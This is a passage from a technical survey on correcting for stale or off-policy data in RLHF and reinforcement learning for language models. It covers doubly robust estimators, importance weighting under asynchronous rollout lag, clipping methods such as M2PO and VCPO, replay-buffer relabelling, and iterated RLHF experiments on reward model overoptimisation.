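If the preference model is correct, its errors average zero, so weighting them adds no bias. Correct ratios also remove the bias, because the second term then exactly offsets the preference model's error. When both are slightly wrong, the remaining bias depends on the product of the two errors, so two errors of 10% contribute about 1%.

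The proof multiplies that product by the largest ratio, which has to be bounded. A largest ratio of 2 turns an error of 1% into 2%, but a ratio of 131 pushes the bound above 1, where it no longer constrains a probability. The theory also assumes that the preference model was trained on separate data, because a model that had memorised the labels would show no errors to measure. Splitting the dataset can provide that separate data.

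Double robustness doesn't solve the problem of missing coverage. If the preference model overrates a response C that appears in no old pair, the first term includes wins that C would not actually get. The second term cannot correct this error because the dataset has no comparisons involving C. An error in one component is tolerable only if the other is accurate on the responses the current policy generates, and old comparisons may not be enough to make either accurate there.

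Xu and colleagues tested the estimator on film reviews, using a sentiment classifier to define the true preferences. Their wrong preference model returned random numbers, and their wrong behaviour policy was the base model before fine-tuning. These are the typical errors (root mean squares) with a seven-billion-parameter model, where the quantity to estimate lies between 0 and 1:

| Preference model | Behaviour policy | Error with 500 pairs | Error with 3,000 pairs |
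|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.51 | 0.21 |

Getting one component right helps a great deal, but when the preference model is wrong, the error almost stops shrinking after 1,000 pairs. In theory, it should approach zero. The experiment clipped the ratios at 100, so the remaining error may be bias from clipping.

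Doubly robust preference optimization (DRPO) trains a policy to maximise the estimate minus a KL penalty. On summarisation with a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, GPT-4o mini preferred DRPO's summaries to those of seven DPO variants between 57.5% and 98.5% of the time. DRPO also clearly beat PPO and ordinary DPO. On Anthropic's dialogue data, the version with a Bradley-Terry preference model beat PPO 57% of the time and roughly tied with DPO. A version with a more flexible preference model did best.

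These results do not show how much the weights contribute, because none of the nine baselines is DRPO without the second term. The gains over DPO could come mostly from fresh responses, since DRPO samples two or three new responses per prompt at each update and scores them with the preference model, whereas DPO learns only from the fixed pairs. Training also clips the ratios to between 0.04 and 2.5, which limits how much the second term can correct.

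### Unknown or mixed behaviour policies

Calculating a true importance weight requires the probability that the behaviour policy gave to the response. A developer who generated the data can record this probability. It has to reflect the sampling settings as well as the model, because a lower temperature makes likely tokens more likely. For example, if a token has a probability of 0.60 and the only alternative has 0.40, a temperature of 0.7 raises the first to 0.64. Over 100 such tokens, using the unadjusted probabilities would make the weight wrong by a factor of about 730.

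Public datasets often contain responses from models whose probabilities are unavailable. In that case, Xu and colleagues estimate the behaviour policy by fine-tuning a model on the dataset's responses. For the dialogue data, they used both the preferred and the rejected responses. Fine-tuning only on the preferred responses would estimate a better policy than the one that generated the data. Small errors also compound across tokens. If the estimated probability of every token is 1% too low, a pair of 100-token responses gets a weight about 7.5 times too large.

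If several known policies wrote the data, the denominator should be their mixture. When both responses in a pair come from the same policy, the pair's weight is

$$w=\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\sum_j \alpha_j\,\pi_j(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_j(y_l\mid x)}$$

where α_j is the share of pairs from policy π_j. Averaging each response's probability separately would be wrong, because it would describe a dataset in which the two responses can come from different policies.

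A mixture can also keep the weights from becoming too large. If a tenth of the pairs come from the current policy, the denominator is at least a tenth of the numerator, so no weight can exceed 10. Relative weights impose the same limit, but here the dataset actually contains pairs from the current policy, which add judgments of responses that the older policies never generated.

Other methods avoid estimating the behaviour policy. WPO leaves it out, which leads to the double counting already described, and Barla and colleagues use agreement between several policies instead of weights. A developer can also move the policy towards the data before preference training by fine-tuning it on the preferred responses. Matrenok and colleagues treat this extra round as a hyperparameter for each algorithm, even when the model is already instruction-tuned. It reduces the initial mismatch, but the policy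 starts moving away from the data again at the first preference update.

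## Training on delayed and replayed rollouts

Stale samples can bias the policy update even when every reward is correct. Reinforcement learning makes each response more or less probable according to its reward, and the right update averages these changes over the responses the current policy would write. If an older policy wrote the rollouts, the average instead weights responses by how often that policy writes them.

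Suppose a policy can answer a prompt with P, which deserves a reward of 1, or Q, which deserves 0.5. The old policy chose each half the time, and the current policy chooses P 70% of the time. Training adjusts one number, the log-odds of P against Q. Raising it increases P's log-probability at a rate of 0.3 and lowers Q's at a rate of 0.7, so the correct gradient is

$$0.7\times 1\times 0.3\;-\;0.3\times 0.5\times 0.7\;=\;0.105$$

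and training should make P more likely. Averaging over the old policy's responses gives

$$0.5\times 1\times 0.3\;-\;0.5\times 0.5\times 0.7\;=\;-0.025$$

which makes the better answer less likely. More rollouts from the old policy would only estimate −0.025 more precisely. Importance weights (1.4 for P and 0.6 for Q) restore the correct value. But real responses can run to thousands of tokens, where full weights become unmanageable, so most training methods apply only part of the correction.

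### How rollouts fall behind

Lag is the number of updates between sampling a rollout and training on it. It arises even when generation and training alternate. PPO and GRPO usually generate a large batch, split it into mini-batches and make one update on each. With N mini-batches, the last update uses rollouts that are N − 1 updates old. A second pass over the batch increases the lag.

Asynchronous systems add more lag between the policy that generates responses and the policy being trained. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement. Each worker generates a group of responses with the policy version it had when it started, then puts the group in a shared buffer. The trainer takes whatever groups are ready, so a batch used at version 8 may contain groups from versions 5 and 7, with lags of 3 and 1.

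Developers accept this lag because response times vary so much. Lambert notes that one slow answer can hold up a whole batch. *Prosperity Before Collapse* (Zheng, Zhao and Chen, 2026) reports that a single round of generation can take more than 100 minutes in software repair tasks. GRPO makes the problem worse because it compares responses within a group. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that training can't use a group until its last response is complete, and the other responses become stale in the meantime. Discarding late rollouts would limit the lag, but it would bias training toward short responses.

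*Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) describes a system that overlaps generation and training without lag, so it stays strictly on-policy. This is possible if the trainer computes gradients on finished responses but leaves the weights unchanged until the batch is complete. The system must still wait for the slowest response before starting the next batch.

### What clipping does

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, which is the response's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of four answers is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the advantages are 1.73 for the correct answer and −0.58 for each of the others. For each token, training then maximises

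$$\min\big(\rho A,\;\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where A is the advantage and ρ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. PPO uses the same formula but gets its advantages from a value network. With the common setting ε = 0.2, the formula has these effects:

| Advantage | Token ratio ρ | Effect on the token |
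|---|---|---|
| Positive | Up to 1.2 | Becomes more probable, with the update scaled by ρ |
| Positive | Above 1.2 | No update |
| Negative | Below 0.8 | No update |
| Negative | 0.8 or more, without limit | Becomes less probable, with the update scaled by ρ |

In the case shown in the last row, nothing limits the size of the update, so a token with a negative advantage and a ratio of 50 gets an update 50 times the normal size. For this reason, He and colleagues exclude plain GRPO from their convergence guarantee.

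Clipping also can't reverse an update that has already moved the policy too far. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026) note in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* that when training starts from the policy that generated the batch, every ratio is 1 and the first update is never clipped. If that update is large, later clipping only removes gradients from the affected tokens.

### Token-level, sequence-level and uncorrected updates

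Even without clipping, a token ratio corrects only for the choice of one token. The text before and after that token is still sampled from the old policy.

| Weight on each token's update | What the update estimates on average | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| None | The policy gradient with the old policy's responses in place of the current policy's | Can point the wrong way, as with P and Q |
| The ratio for that token | The effect of the current policy's choice of that token, if the old policy writes everything before and after it | Misses changes elsewhere in the response |
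| The product of all the ratios in the response | The true gradient for the current policy | A few responses can dominate |

Suppose a model can start a proof with algebra or with a diagram. Under the old policy that generated the rollouts, algebra led to a correct proof 20% of the time and a diagram 50%. The current model succeeds with algebra 90% of the time. Token weighting still estimates algebra's success rate at 20%, so it lowers the probability of choosing algebra. Sequence weighting multiplies each success with algebra by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, which gives the correct 90%.

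Sequence weights have high variance, and experiments have not settled whether they work better than token weights. In *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (Bai, Yao and Zhang, 2026), token weights worked better than sequence weights or no weights for Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters trained on mathematics. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses sequence weights. Capping the sequence weight at 8 delayed collapse the longest among the clipping and masking methods tested.

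Bai and colleagues also prove that token weighting can lead to the right policy even if individual updates point in slightly wrong directions. Their method adds a KL penalty to each token, based on how far the policy has moved from a periodically refreshed reference policy at that token and all later ones. The average update is then zero only at the policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty, whatever mixture of older policies generated the rollouts. The proof requires good coverage and a sufficiently flexible policy. The practical version shortens and limits the penalties, so the guarantee doesn't automatically apply to it. It still scored higher than GRPO in all seven off-policy comparisons, by up to 2.6 percentage points.

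The bias also depends on whether a method caps each response's sequence weight or the group's average. Suppose the four responses in a group have ratios of 2.5, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Capping each ratio at 1.2 cuts the first response's influence by more than half. He and colleagues instead cap the group's average ratio, which is 1.0 here, so nothing changes. The average ratio approaches 1 over many responses from the old policy, so large groups rarely exceed the cap and the bias disappears as groups grow. Capping each response separately can leave some bias however large the groups are.

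### Asynchronous RLHF with a learned reward

*Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much lag preference training can tolerate. The policy was a 410-million-parameter Pythia model that summarised Reddit posts. A fixed reward model scored the summaries during training, and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model judged the results.

To control the lag, the team generated N mini-batches of 512 responses with one policy and then made one update on each. They varied N from 1 to 64. At N = 64, the policy generates new responses only four times in a run of 256 updates, and the last mini-batch in each set is 63 updates old when it is used.

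PPO did best with N = 1, almost as well with N = 2, and worse as N grew further. At any given KL divergence from the starting policy, its win rate was about the same for every N. The lag therefore seems to have slowed PPO's progress without worsening the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence.

The team compared PPO with three other methods. RLOO replaces PPO's value network with an average over other samples. Online DPO samples two responses, ranks them with the reward model and applies the DPO loss. Best-of-2 trains the policy to imitate the higher-scoring response. PPO performed best without lag, but online DPO was by far the most robust to lag and the only method that still learned a reasonable amount with N = 64.

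Noukhovitch and colleagues suggest that online DPO is robust because it contrasts a better response with a worse one, since Best-of-2 also samples two responses but lost much of its performance as N grew. This conflicts with Tang and colleagues' earlier finding that Best-of-2 was *less* sensitive to the order of its data than a contrastive loss. One possible reason is that Tang and colleagues' shuffled data included responses from later policies, which were often better. Imitating those may help, while imitating responses from an earlier version holds the policy back.

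Larger policies tolerated more lag. The policy with 2.8 billion parameters ended close to the best result even at N = 64, whereas the smallest policy was well behind by N = 16. A larger reward model reduced overoptimization but did not make training more robust to lag.

The team then built a real asynchronous system with a lag of only one update:

| Task and model | Synchronous result | Asynchronous result | Synchronous time | Asynchronous time |
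|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chat, Llama 3.1 8B | 57.2% win rate | 57.2% win rate | 230 | 142 |
| School mathematics, Rho 1B | 52.2% correct | 52.6% correct | 218 minutes | 129 minutes |

Noukhovitch and colleagues describe these runs as 38% and 68% faster. The first figure means that the chat run took 38% less time, while the second means that the mathematics run was 68% faster, which is equivalent to taking 41% less time. These results show that a lag of one update does almost no harm, but they don't show that preference training can tolerate a lag of 64.

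### Mathematics at a lag of 256 updates

Most later work uses tasks with checkable answers and much longer lags. Zheng and colleagues stored each batch of rollouts and trained on it once, at least 256 updates later. Their "fresh" baseline also had a lag of up to three updates, because each batch was split into four mini-batches.

With ordinary GRPO, accuracy fell steadily as the lag rose from 0 to 256. Without clipping, a run with a lag of 256 at first learned much faster than with clipping, sometimes as fast as the baseline trained on fresh rollouts, but it later collapsed. The old rollouts therefore contained useful information, some of which clipping discarded.

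Clipping removed only about 1.2% of tokens in the stale run with Qwen2.5-32B, compared with 0.05% in the fresh run, but these tokens were unusually important. The team examined 90 million tokens and found that those with ratios far from 1 tended to have high entropy, meaning that the policy had spread its probability over many possible next tokens. Many were words such as "thus" and "verify", which start a new step of reasoning.

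M2PO limits the average of (log ρ)² across a batch to 0.04. It considers only tokens that ordinary clipping could affect and removes the most extreme ones until the average is low enough. Suppose 90 such tokens have a ratio ρ of about 1.01, nine have a ratio of 1.3 and one has a ratio of 10. Ordinary clipping stops the updates for the ten tokens with ratios of 1.3 or more. The average of (log ρ)² is 0.059, and M2PO brings it below 0.04 by removing only the token with a ratio of 10.

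The table gives average accuracy on eight sets of mathematics problems:

| Model | GRPO, fresh | GRPO, lag of 256 | M2PO, lag of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.2% | 22.5% | 25.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 49.3% | 45.7% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 33.0% | 30.4% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 50.7% | 40.1% | 51.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 53.6% | 46.7% | 55.1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 51.6% | 47.0% | 52.6% |

M2PO recovers nearly all of the performance lost to stale rollouts, but this doesn't show that lag is harmless, because the comparison is between M2PO on stale rollouts and GRPO on fresh ones. M2PO on fresh rollouts might do better than both. Zheng and colleagues also choose the checkpoint with the best average on the same eight benchmarks they report, which raises every score and can hide a late decline.

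Other work also finds that the damage is concentrated in a small share of tokens. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) also recovered strong early learning by widening the clipping range to between 0 and 5. It traced collapse to updates on the text that follows tokens that have a negative advantage and are very unlikely under the current policy. The current policy would rarely reach that text, so those updates have little bearing on the mistakes it actually makes. *BAPO* (2025) found that more staleness makes GRPO's entropy fall faster, which leaves the policy less able to explore.

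M2PO may not be the best available correction. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) reports that its method, MinPRO, beat M2PO by 1.4 points on average at the longer of its test lags.

### Lag, learning rate and collapse

Song and colleagues, who found that longer delivery intervals require lower learning rates, also measured when collapse happens, which they define as an abrupt, severe drop in the average reward from the verifier. This table shows how many updates their two Llama models completed before collapsing, which were the same for both.

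| Learning rate | New weights every 8 updates | Every 16 updates | Every 32 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | Stable | 160 | 160 |
| 10⁻⁷ | Stable | Stable | 320 |

Let S be the number of updates between deliveries of new weights, η the learning rate and t the number of updates before collapse. Two rules summarise the results:

$$\text{collapse occurs if } S\eta \gtrsim 3\times 10^{-6}\qquad\text{and then}\qquad t\,\eta \approx 3.2\times 10^{-5}$$

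The interval affects whether a run collapses, but among runs that collapse, only the learning rate affects the timing. With an interval of 16, cutting the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁷ only postpones the collapse from update 32 to update 160. The reward can rise for most of that time, so a short test would make the change look successful.

To check whether their stable runs would collapse later, Song and colleagues trained the larger model for about 1,400 updates with an interval of 32 and learning rates of up to 8 × 10⁻⁸. None of these runs collapsed, although the run with the highest rate would have collapsed at update 400 under the second rule. This places the boundary for Sη between 2.56 × 10⁻⁶ and 3.2 × 10⁻⁶.

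The constants are specific to the setup. Qwen3-8B, tested only with an interval of 16, took twice as long to collapse at each unstable learning rate. The exact match between the columns is partly due to coarse measurement. The team could date a collapse only to the nearest delivery of weights, so with an interval of 32, the earliest collapse they could record was at update 32.

The boundary also cannot be a general limit on lag. Under Song and colleagues' theory, a constant lag of 256 updates would be safe for their Llama models only at a learning rate below about 6 × 10⁻⁹, far lower than any they tested. Yet Zheng and colleagues' clipped GRPO runs lost accuracy at that lag but did not collapse. The two groups used different models, data and delay patterns, so a developer would need to find the boundary again for each new setup.

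Huang and colleagues adjust the learning rate automatically. Their method, variance-controlled policy optimization (VCPO), calculates the effective sample size of each batch from its sequence weights. In a run with a lag of ten updates, this number fell before the KL divergence shot up and the reward collapsed. VCPO therefore sets the learning rate to

$$\eta_{\text{eff}}=\eta\,\sqrt{\frac{\text{effective share of the stale batch}}{\text{effective share of a fresh batch}}}$$

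where a batch's effective share is its effective sample size divided by its actual size. If 100 stale rollouts are worth only four equally weighted ones, and a fresh batch has an effective share of 1, the learning rate falls to a fifth of its normal value. VCPO also chooses the baseline that it subtracts from the rewards so as to minimise the variance of the weighted update. This gives the most influence to responses with large weights and large gradients.

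Huang and colleagues report stable training with lags of up to 128 updates for models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They also report that VCPO, with a lag of only two updates, matched the best synchronous accuracy on a long mathematics task with tools in about 42 hours instead of 105. Like Noukhovitch and colleagues, they demonstrated the time saving at a very short lag and used a much longer one to test stability.

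### Drift towards the old policy

Huang and colleagues attribute collapse mainly to variance. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, attribute it to a small bias that accumulates. They split the uncorrected update at each token into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[R\,s]\;=\;\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[R]\;\mathbb{E}_q[s]}_{\text{drift}}\;+\;\underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}_q(R,\,s)}_{\text{signal}}$$

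Here q is the policy that wrote the token, R is the reward or advantage, and s is the *score*, the change in the parameters that most increases the token's log-probability. In the example with P and Q, the average reward under the old policy is 0.75 and the average score is 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.7 = −0.2. The drift is their product, −0.15. Adding the signal, 0.125, gives the wrong answer of −0.025.

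The drift does not depend on which answer is better. If P and Q both had a reward of 1, there would be nothing to learn, but the uncorrected update would still be −0.2, moving the policy back towards the one that generated the rollouts. Full importance weights would remove this shift. With the weights capped at 1.2, −0.03 of it remains.

Subtracting the average reward removes the drift for a single choice like this one. GRPO subtracts the average for a whole response, which isn't enough. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time, but 90% of the time once it has found the right first step. After that step, the expected reward is well above the group's average, so the drift pulls every later token towards the old policy, even tokens that don't affect the answer. After a bad first step, the drift pushes later tokens away from the old policy, which could contribute to the runaway movement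 in Song and colleagues' model of collapse.

Score centering subtracts the average score at each token, which leaves only the signal, and it needs no ratios. The generator records its 128 most probable next tokens at each position, and the method approximates the rest. In the P and Q example, the result is 0.125, close to the correct 0.105. The difference remains because the signal still comes from the old policy's mix of answers.

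The strongest evidence for score centering comes from mismatches in numerical precision, a problem related to staleness. Generators often run at lower precision than trainers, so the two can assign different probabilities even with identical weights. Marek and Ryabinin reduced the generator's precision for models of 0.6 to 30 billion parameters and found that score centering matched or beat importance weighting, with a larger advantage at lower precision. For stale rollouts, they report that combining score centering with importance weights beat importance weights alone. These results support their account of drift but don't rule out variance as a second cause, because the best method for stale rollouts still used importance weights.

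### Learning from old rollouts without ratios

Ritter and colleagues changed the objective so that it no longer requires responses from the current policy. Their method, OAPL, looks for the policy that maximises reward minus a KL penalty for moving away from the *generator's* policy μ. The solution has a known form, so training can fit it by least squares:

$$\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}-\big(r(x,y)-\hat V(x)\big)\Big)^2,\qquad \hat V(x)=\beta\log\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}e^{\,r(x,y_i)/\beta}$$

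where G is the number of responses in the group and β is the strength of the penalty. With four responses, one of them correct, and β = 1, V̂ is 0.36. The loss is then zero when the policy makes the correct response 1.90 times as probable as it was under the generator, and each wrong response 0.70 times as probable.

These targets stay the same as the policy changes. An ordinary policy gradient keeps pushing the policy in the direction of an old advantage for as long as training reuses the rollout, but least squares stops pushing once the policy reaches the target. The best solution also doesn't depend on which model generated the responses, if they include enough useful ones and V̂ is accurate. The policy still learns nothing from a problem that the generator never solves.

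OAPL sends new weights to the generator only rarely and empties its buffer each time, so each group comes from a single version of the generator. In programming experiments, the lag reached about 400 updates. The trained model matched or beat DeepCoder, a public model trained with GRPO, on LiveCodeBench, and its training used about a third as many generated responses. OAPL also beat GRPO with importance weights on three mathematics competitions, although this comparison averages the peak accuracies of three runs.

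This is good evidence that training does not inherently require fresh rollouts. The rollouts were old relative to the trainer, but the method measured every change relative to the policy that generated them, and it never combined data from before and after a delivery. A large buffer of rollouts from many past versions of the policy would be a harder test.

### What should carry over to learned rewards

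The bias in the P and Q example comes from arithmetic and doesn't depend on the source of the rewards, so the limits of token ratios, the variance of sequence weights and the drift should also apply to RLHF. Noukhovitch and colleagues tested lags directly with a learned reward and found that short ones are tolerable.

The results at lags of 128, 256 and 400 updates are less certain to carry over to training with a reward model, because they come from tasks with checkable answers. A method that learns more from old rollouts produces more correct answers when a verifier provides the reward, but when a reward model does, it may also exploit the model's errors faster. None of these long-lag experiments measured that effect.

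GRPO's scaling also affects verifier rewards and reward model scores differently. If four answers are all correct, a verifier gives them the same reward, so their advantages are zero. A reward model might score them 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03. Dividing by the small standard deviation turns these scores into advantages from −1.34 to 1.34, about as large as those for real successes and failures. If the differences are only errors in the reward model, reusing the rollouts reinforces those errors repeatedly.

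### Replay buffers and outdated rewards

A *replay buffer* stores past experience so that training can use it many times. If developers update the reward model during training, scores from earlier versions remain in the buffer, which creates a further problem.

Developers can fix this by *relabelling*, which means scoring the stored experience again. A well-known early example is PEBBLE, which Lee, Smith and Abbeel introduced in 2021 for training simulated robots from human preferences. It collects new comparisons during training and recalculates the rewards of all its stored experience whenever it updates the reward model.

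Relabelling a language model's response takes one pass through the reward model, which usually requires much less compute than generating new text. Developers should rescore every response in a group, not just some of them. Suppose an old reward model gave four responses scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0, and a new one gives them 5, 4, 4 and 3. The new scores are all 3 points higher, so the gaps between responses are unchanged. But if a developer rescores only the last response, the group's scores become 2, 1, 1 and 3, and the worst response appears to be the best.

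The robotics system in *EvoHIL* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) updates its reward classifier during training but deliberately leaves rewards already in the buffer unchanged, which gives the network that estimates future rewards a stable history to learn from. The system trains robot arms on tasks such as plugging in a USB connector, and the classifier decides from camera images whether the robot has succeeded. Human confirmations of success are used to update the classifier. A new version must reach a balanced accuracy of 92% on held-out images, and the system then moves the classifier only a tenth of the way towards it.

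The drawback is that past mistakes stay in the buffer. When the scene changed during the robot's candy-pushing task, the classifier's agreement with the human confirmations fell, then recovered to about 96% by the end. Any wrong rewards from before the recovery remained available for training. Zhang and colleagues compared the updated classifier with a fixed one, whose agreement fell to about 46%, but this doesn't show whether relabelling would have done better.

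Relabelling stored responses can make their rewards less accurate, because a reward model that has adapted to new samples may have become worse at scoring old ones. A developer can check by comparing the old and new rewards with human judgements of a few stored responses. Even perfect relabelling leaves the bias that stale rollouts cause in the policy update, because it changes only the rewards.

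## Collecting new comparisons and keeping the old ones

A developer can use *iterated RLHF*, repeating the whole RLHF cycle with new human labels, instead of correcting old samples. Each round requires more labels and computing time, and adds to the accumulated comparisons of responses from policies that are no longer in use.

Anthropic did this early and on a large scale. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe collecting comparisons of their best policies' responses, mixing them with existing comparisons, and training new reward models and policies, roughly every week. Their reward models had become unreliable at high scores, and they attributed this to a lack of good responses in the training data.

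To check that the gain didn't come just from having more data, the researchers trained two 52-billion-parameter policies on datasets of equal size. One dataset had about 44,000 comparisons from the earliest models, while the other had about 15,000 each from the earliest models, best-of-n sampling and RLHF policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixed dataset. Newer responses therefore helped even when the number of labels was held fixed, but the test doesn't show whether the 15,000 comparisons from the earliest models contributed anything.

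The usual practice is to keep old comparisons when collecting new ones. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) defines iterated RLHF so that each round's dataset contains the datasets from all previous rounds.

### Four rounds with a simulated judge

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this practice against the alternatives in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and a gold reward model with seven billion parameters chose between them. They then trained a new proxy reward model with 70 million parameters (160 million in some runs) and used PPO to optimise a 410-million-parameter policy against it. They ran four rounds, with eight random seeds for nearly every setting. Their algorithm uses the same instructions in every round, so later rounds add new responses but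 no new instructions.

The KL penalty was very weak. With a coefficient of 0.0001, it subtracted only 0.02 points of reward at 200 nats from the starting policy, so the policies could move well past the point where their gold scores peaked. In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond about 200 nats and fell below zero.

The team compared three ways of assembling the reward model's training data, restarting the policy from the supervised model each time. By the fourth round, none of them led to a collapse:

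| Training data in round 4 | Number of pairs | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| Newest round only | 1,000 | Positive even at high divergence |
| Equal samples from all four rounds | 1,000 | Slightly better |
| All four rounds pooled | 4,000 | Best, especially between 50 and 200 nats |

The first row isolates the effect of fresh responses quite well. The reward model in round 4 had as many pairs as the one in round 1, on the same instructions, and the policy started from the same place. Only the policy that wrote the pairs had changed. (This is the one setting with four seeds instead of eight.)

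In the second row, older pairs replace three-quarters of the fresh ones, and the result is slightly better. Old comparisons were therefore about as useful as new ones, as long as the dataset also contained some new ones.

The advantage of pooling is harder to interpret because pooling also quadruples the dataset. Gao and colleagues' reward models barely beat chance with fewer than about 2,000 pairs, so going from 1,000 to 4,000 probably helps a lot regardless of the pairs' age. The experiment has no arm with 4,000 pairs from the latest policy, which would show how much harm staleness does. The choice is simpler for a developer, because all three methods require 4,000 labels over the four rounds and two of them leave most of those labels out of the final reward model. Pooling only adds training time, since it processes 10,000 pairs over the four rounds instead of 4,000.

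Combining the reward models from different rounds worked less well than pooling the data from those rounds. With 70-million-parameter models, averaging either the scores or the parameters did about as well as using the newest model alone. With 160-million-parameter models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest one came close to pooling the data by the fourth round, but both methods require running every past reward model during policy training.

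For most methods, gains shrank after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of learned and gold scores, because an average can hide errors at the top of the range, where they do the most damage. The distributions grew apart again at high divergence in every round. This measure doesn't account for which response received which score, so it would miss an error such as a reward model swapping the scores of two equally common responses.

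### Why old comparisons stay useful

The earlier example in which x measures a response's detail shows the risk of discarding old pairs. The true reward is 4x − x², and the reward model is ax + bx², trained from a = b = 0 in each round. The model learns from the first policy's pairs to reward ever more detail, so the policy moves to x = 3 and x = 4. Labellers now prefer x = 3 to x = 4.

| Comparisons used in round 2 | a | b | Detail with the highest learned reward | Its true reward |
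|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest only | −0.06 | −0.42 | 0 | 0 |
| Both rounds | 4 | −1 | 2 | 4 |

A reward model trained only on the new pairs learns that less detail is better, and optimizing against it moves the policy back to x = 0. Training only on a third round of labels collected there would move the policy forward again. The first two rounds together identify the true reward.

Pooling can hurt if the reward model is too restricted to fit both rounds. A linear model θx fitted to equal numbers of pairs from each round gets θ = 0 and gives every response the same reward, while the new pairs alone give θ = −3, which is right for the current policy. This is probably a minor concern in practice, since even Wolf and colleagues' 70-million-parameter reward models did best with pooled data.

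The old pairs are also useful when the policy restarts from the supervised model. Its early responses resemble those in the first round's comparisons, and its later ones move towards those in the newer rounds, so the reward model has to be accurate throughout the policy's training. This is an inference from the design, but it would explain why mixing old and fresh pairs worked as well as using fresh pairs alone.

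Repeated rounds may never converge, even with pooling. Wolf and colleagues call a reward model *performatively stable* if training a policy against it and then refitting it to that policy's responses returns the same reward model. A known theorem guarantees convergence to such a model, but one of its conditions is that a small change in the reward model changes the policy's outputs only slightly. Reinforcement learning generally violates this condition. For example, with a KL coefficient of 0.0001, a reward 0.001 points higher multiplies a response's odds under the optimal policy by about 22,000.

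### Restarting the policy

Wolf and colleagues also varied where each round's policy started. Restarting from the supervised model was the most robust choice. When they continued from the previous round's policy, the policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Restarted policies improved in every round with the same method of sampling comparisons.

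A compromise method starts each policy at a weighted average of the previous round's initial and final parameters. It improved steadily on average and worked better with the larger reward model, but it did not recover the most badly overoptimized seeds.

A better reward model can't easily repair such a policy, because the policy learns only from responses that it samples. Suppose the supervised model writes a good answer 10% of the time, and an overoptimized policy writes it 0.1% of the time and a bad answer otherwise. In 100 samples, the overoptimized policy has about a one in ten chance of producing the good answer. The expected gradient that raises the good answer's log-odds is also about 90 times smaller than for the supervised model. Wolf and colleagues likewise attribute this difficulty to falling entropy.

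Restarting the policy each round discards its earlier training and limits how far training can take any one policy. Restarting may be unnecessary if each round stops before the policy collapses. Ackermann and colleagues got better results in their reweighting experiments by continuing from the previous policy, but their stages were short enough that the policy had not yet collapsed.

### Retraining on human labels

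The simulated judge in these experiments never changes its standards, while people might. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, report on 15 successive versions of a chat model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, with human annotators comparing the responses. The reward models have 70 billion parameters, and each trains on all the batches collected so far. The table gives their accuracy on comparisons of replies to recorded conversations from late 2024:

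| Latest batch in training | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Each reward model did poorly on batches it had not trained on. Adding a batch to the training data raised accuracy on that batch and lowered accuracy on older ones by no more than a point. When annotators chatted with the model and judged its replies as they went, accuracy on future batches was only 50% to 55%. Nie and colleagues say the old and new labels were compatible because they kept the annotation guidelines nearly constant. These results are good evidence for pooling old and new comparisons when the guidelines stay the same.

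They are weaker evidence about how quickly comparisons go stale. The September model's accuracy drops at once on later batches and then stays about level, whereas it should fall steadily if policy drift were the main cause. The drop may instead come from differences in each batch's mix of characters and users, or from similarities between the training and test pairs within a batch.

Retraining did not end overoptimization here either. The reward model for user conversations scored version 12's responses higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%. But engagement depth fell by 2.9% in a seven-day test with real users. The team then capped this win rate at 65%, although a single failure is weak evidence for that exact number. Later versions improved engagement again.

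Prompts can also become stale, because in a conversation they contain the model's own earlier replies. Collecting new responses to old conversations therefore refreshes only part of the data. Nie and colleagues ran reinforcement learning twice from the same checkpoint, once with prompts from the latest model's conversations and once with prompts from those of older versions. Engagement depth was 10.6% higher with the newer prompts than with the older ones.

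### Retraining periodically or continuously

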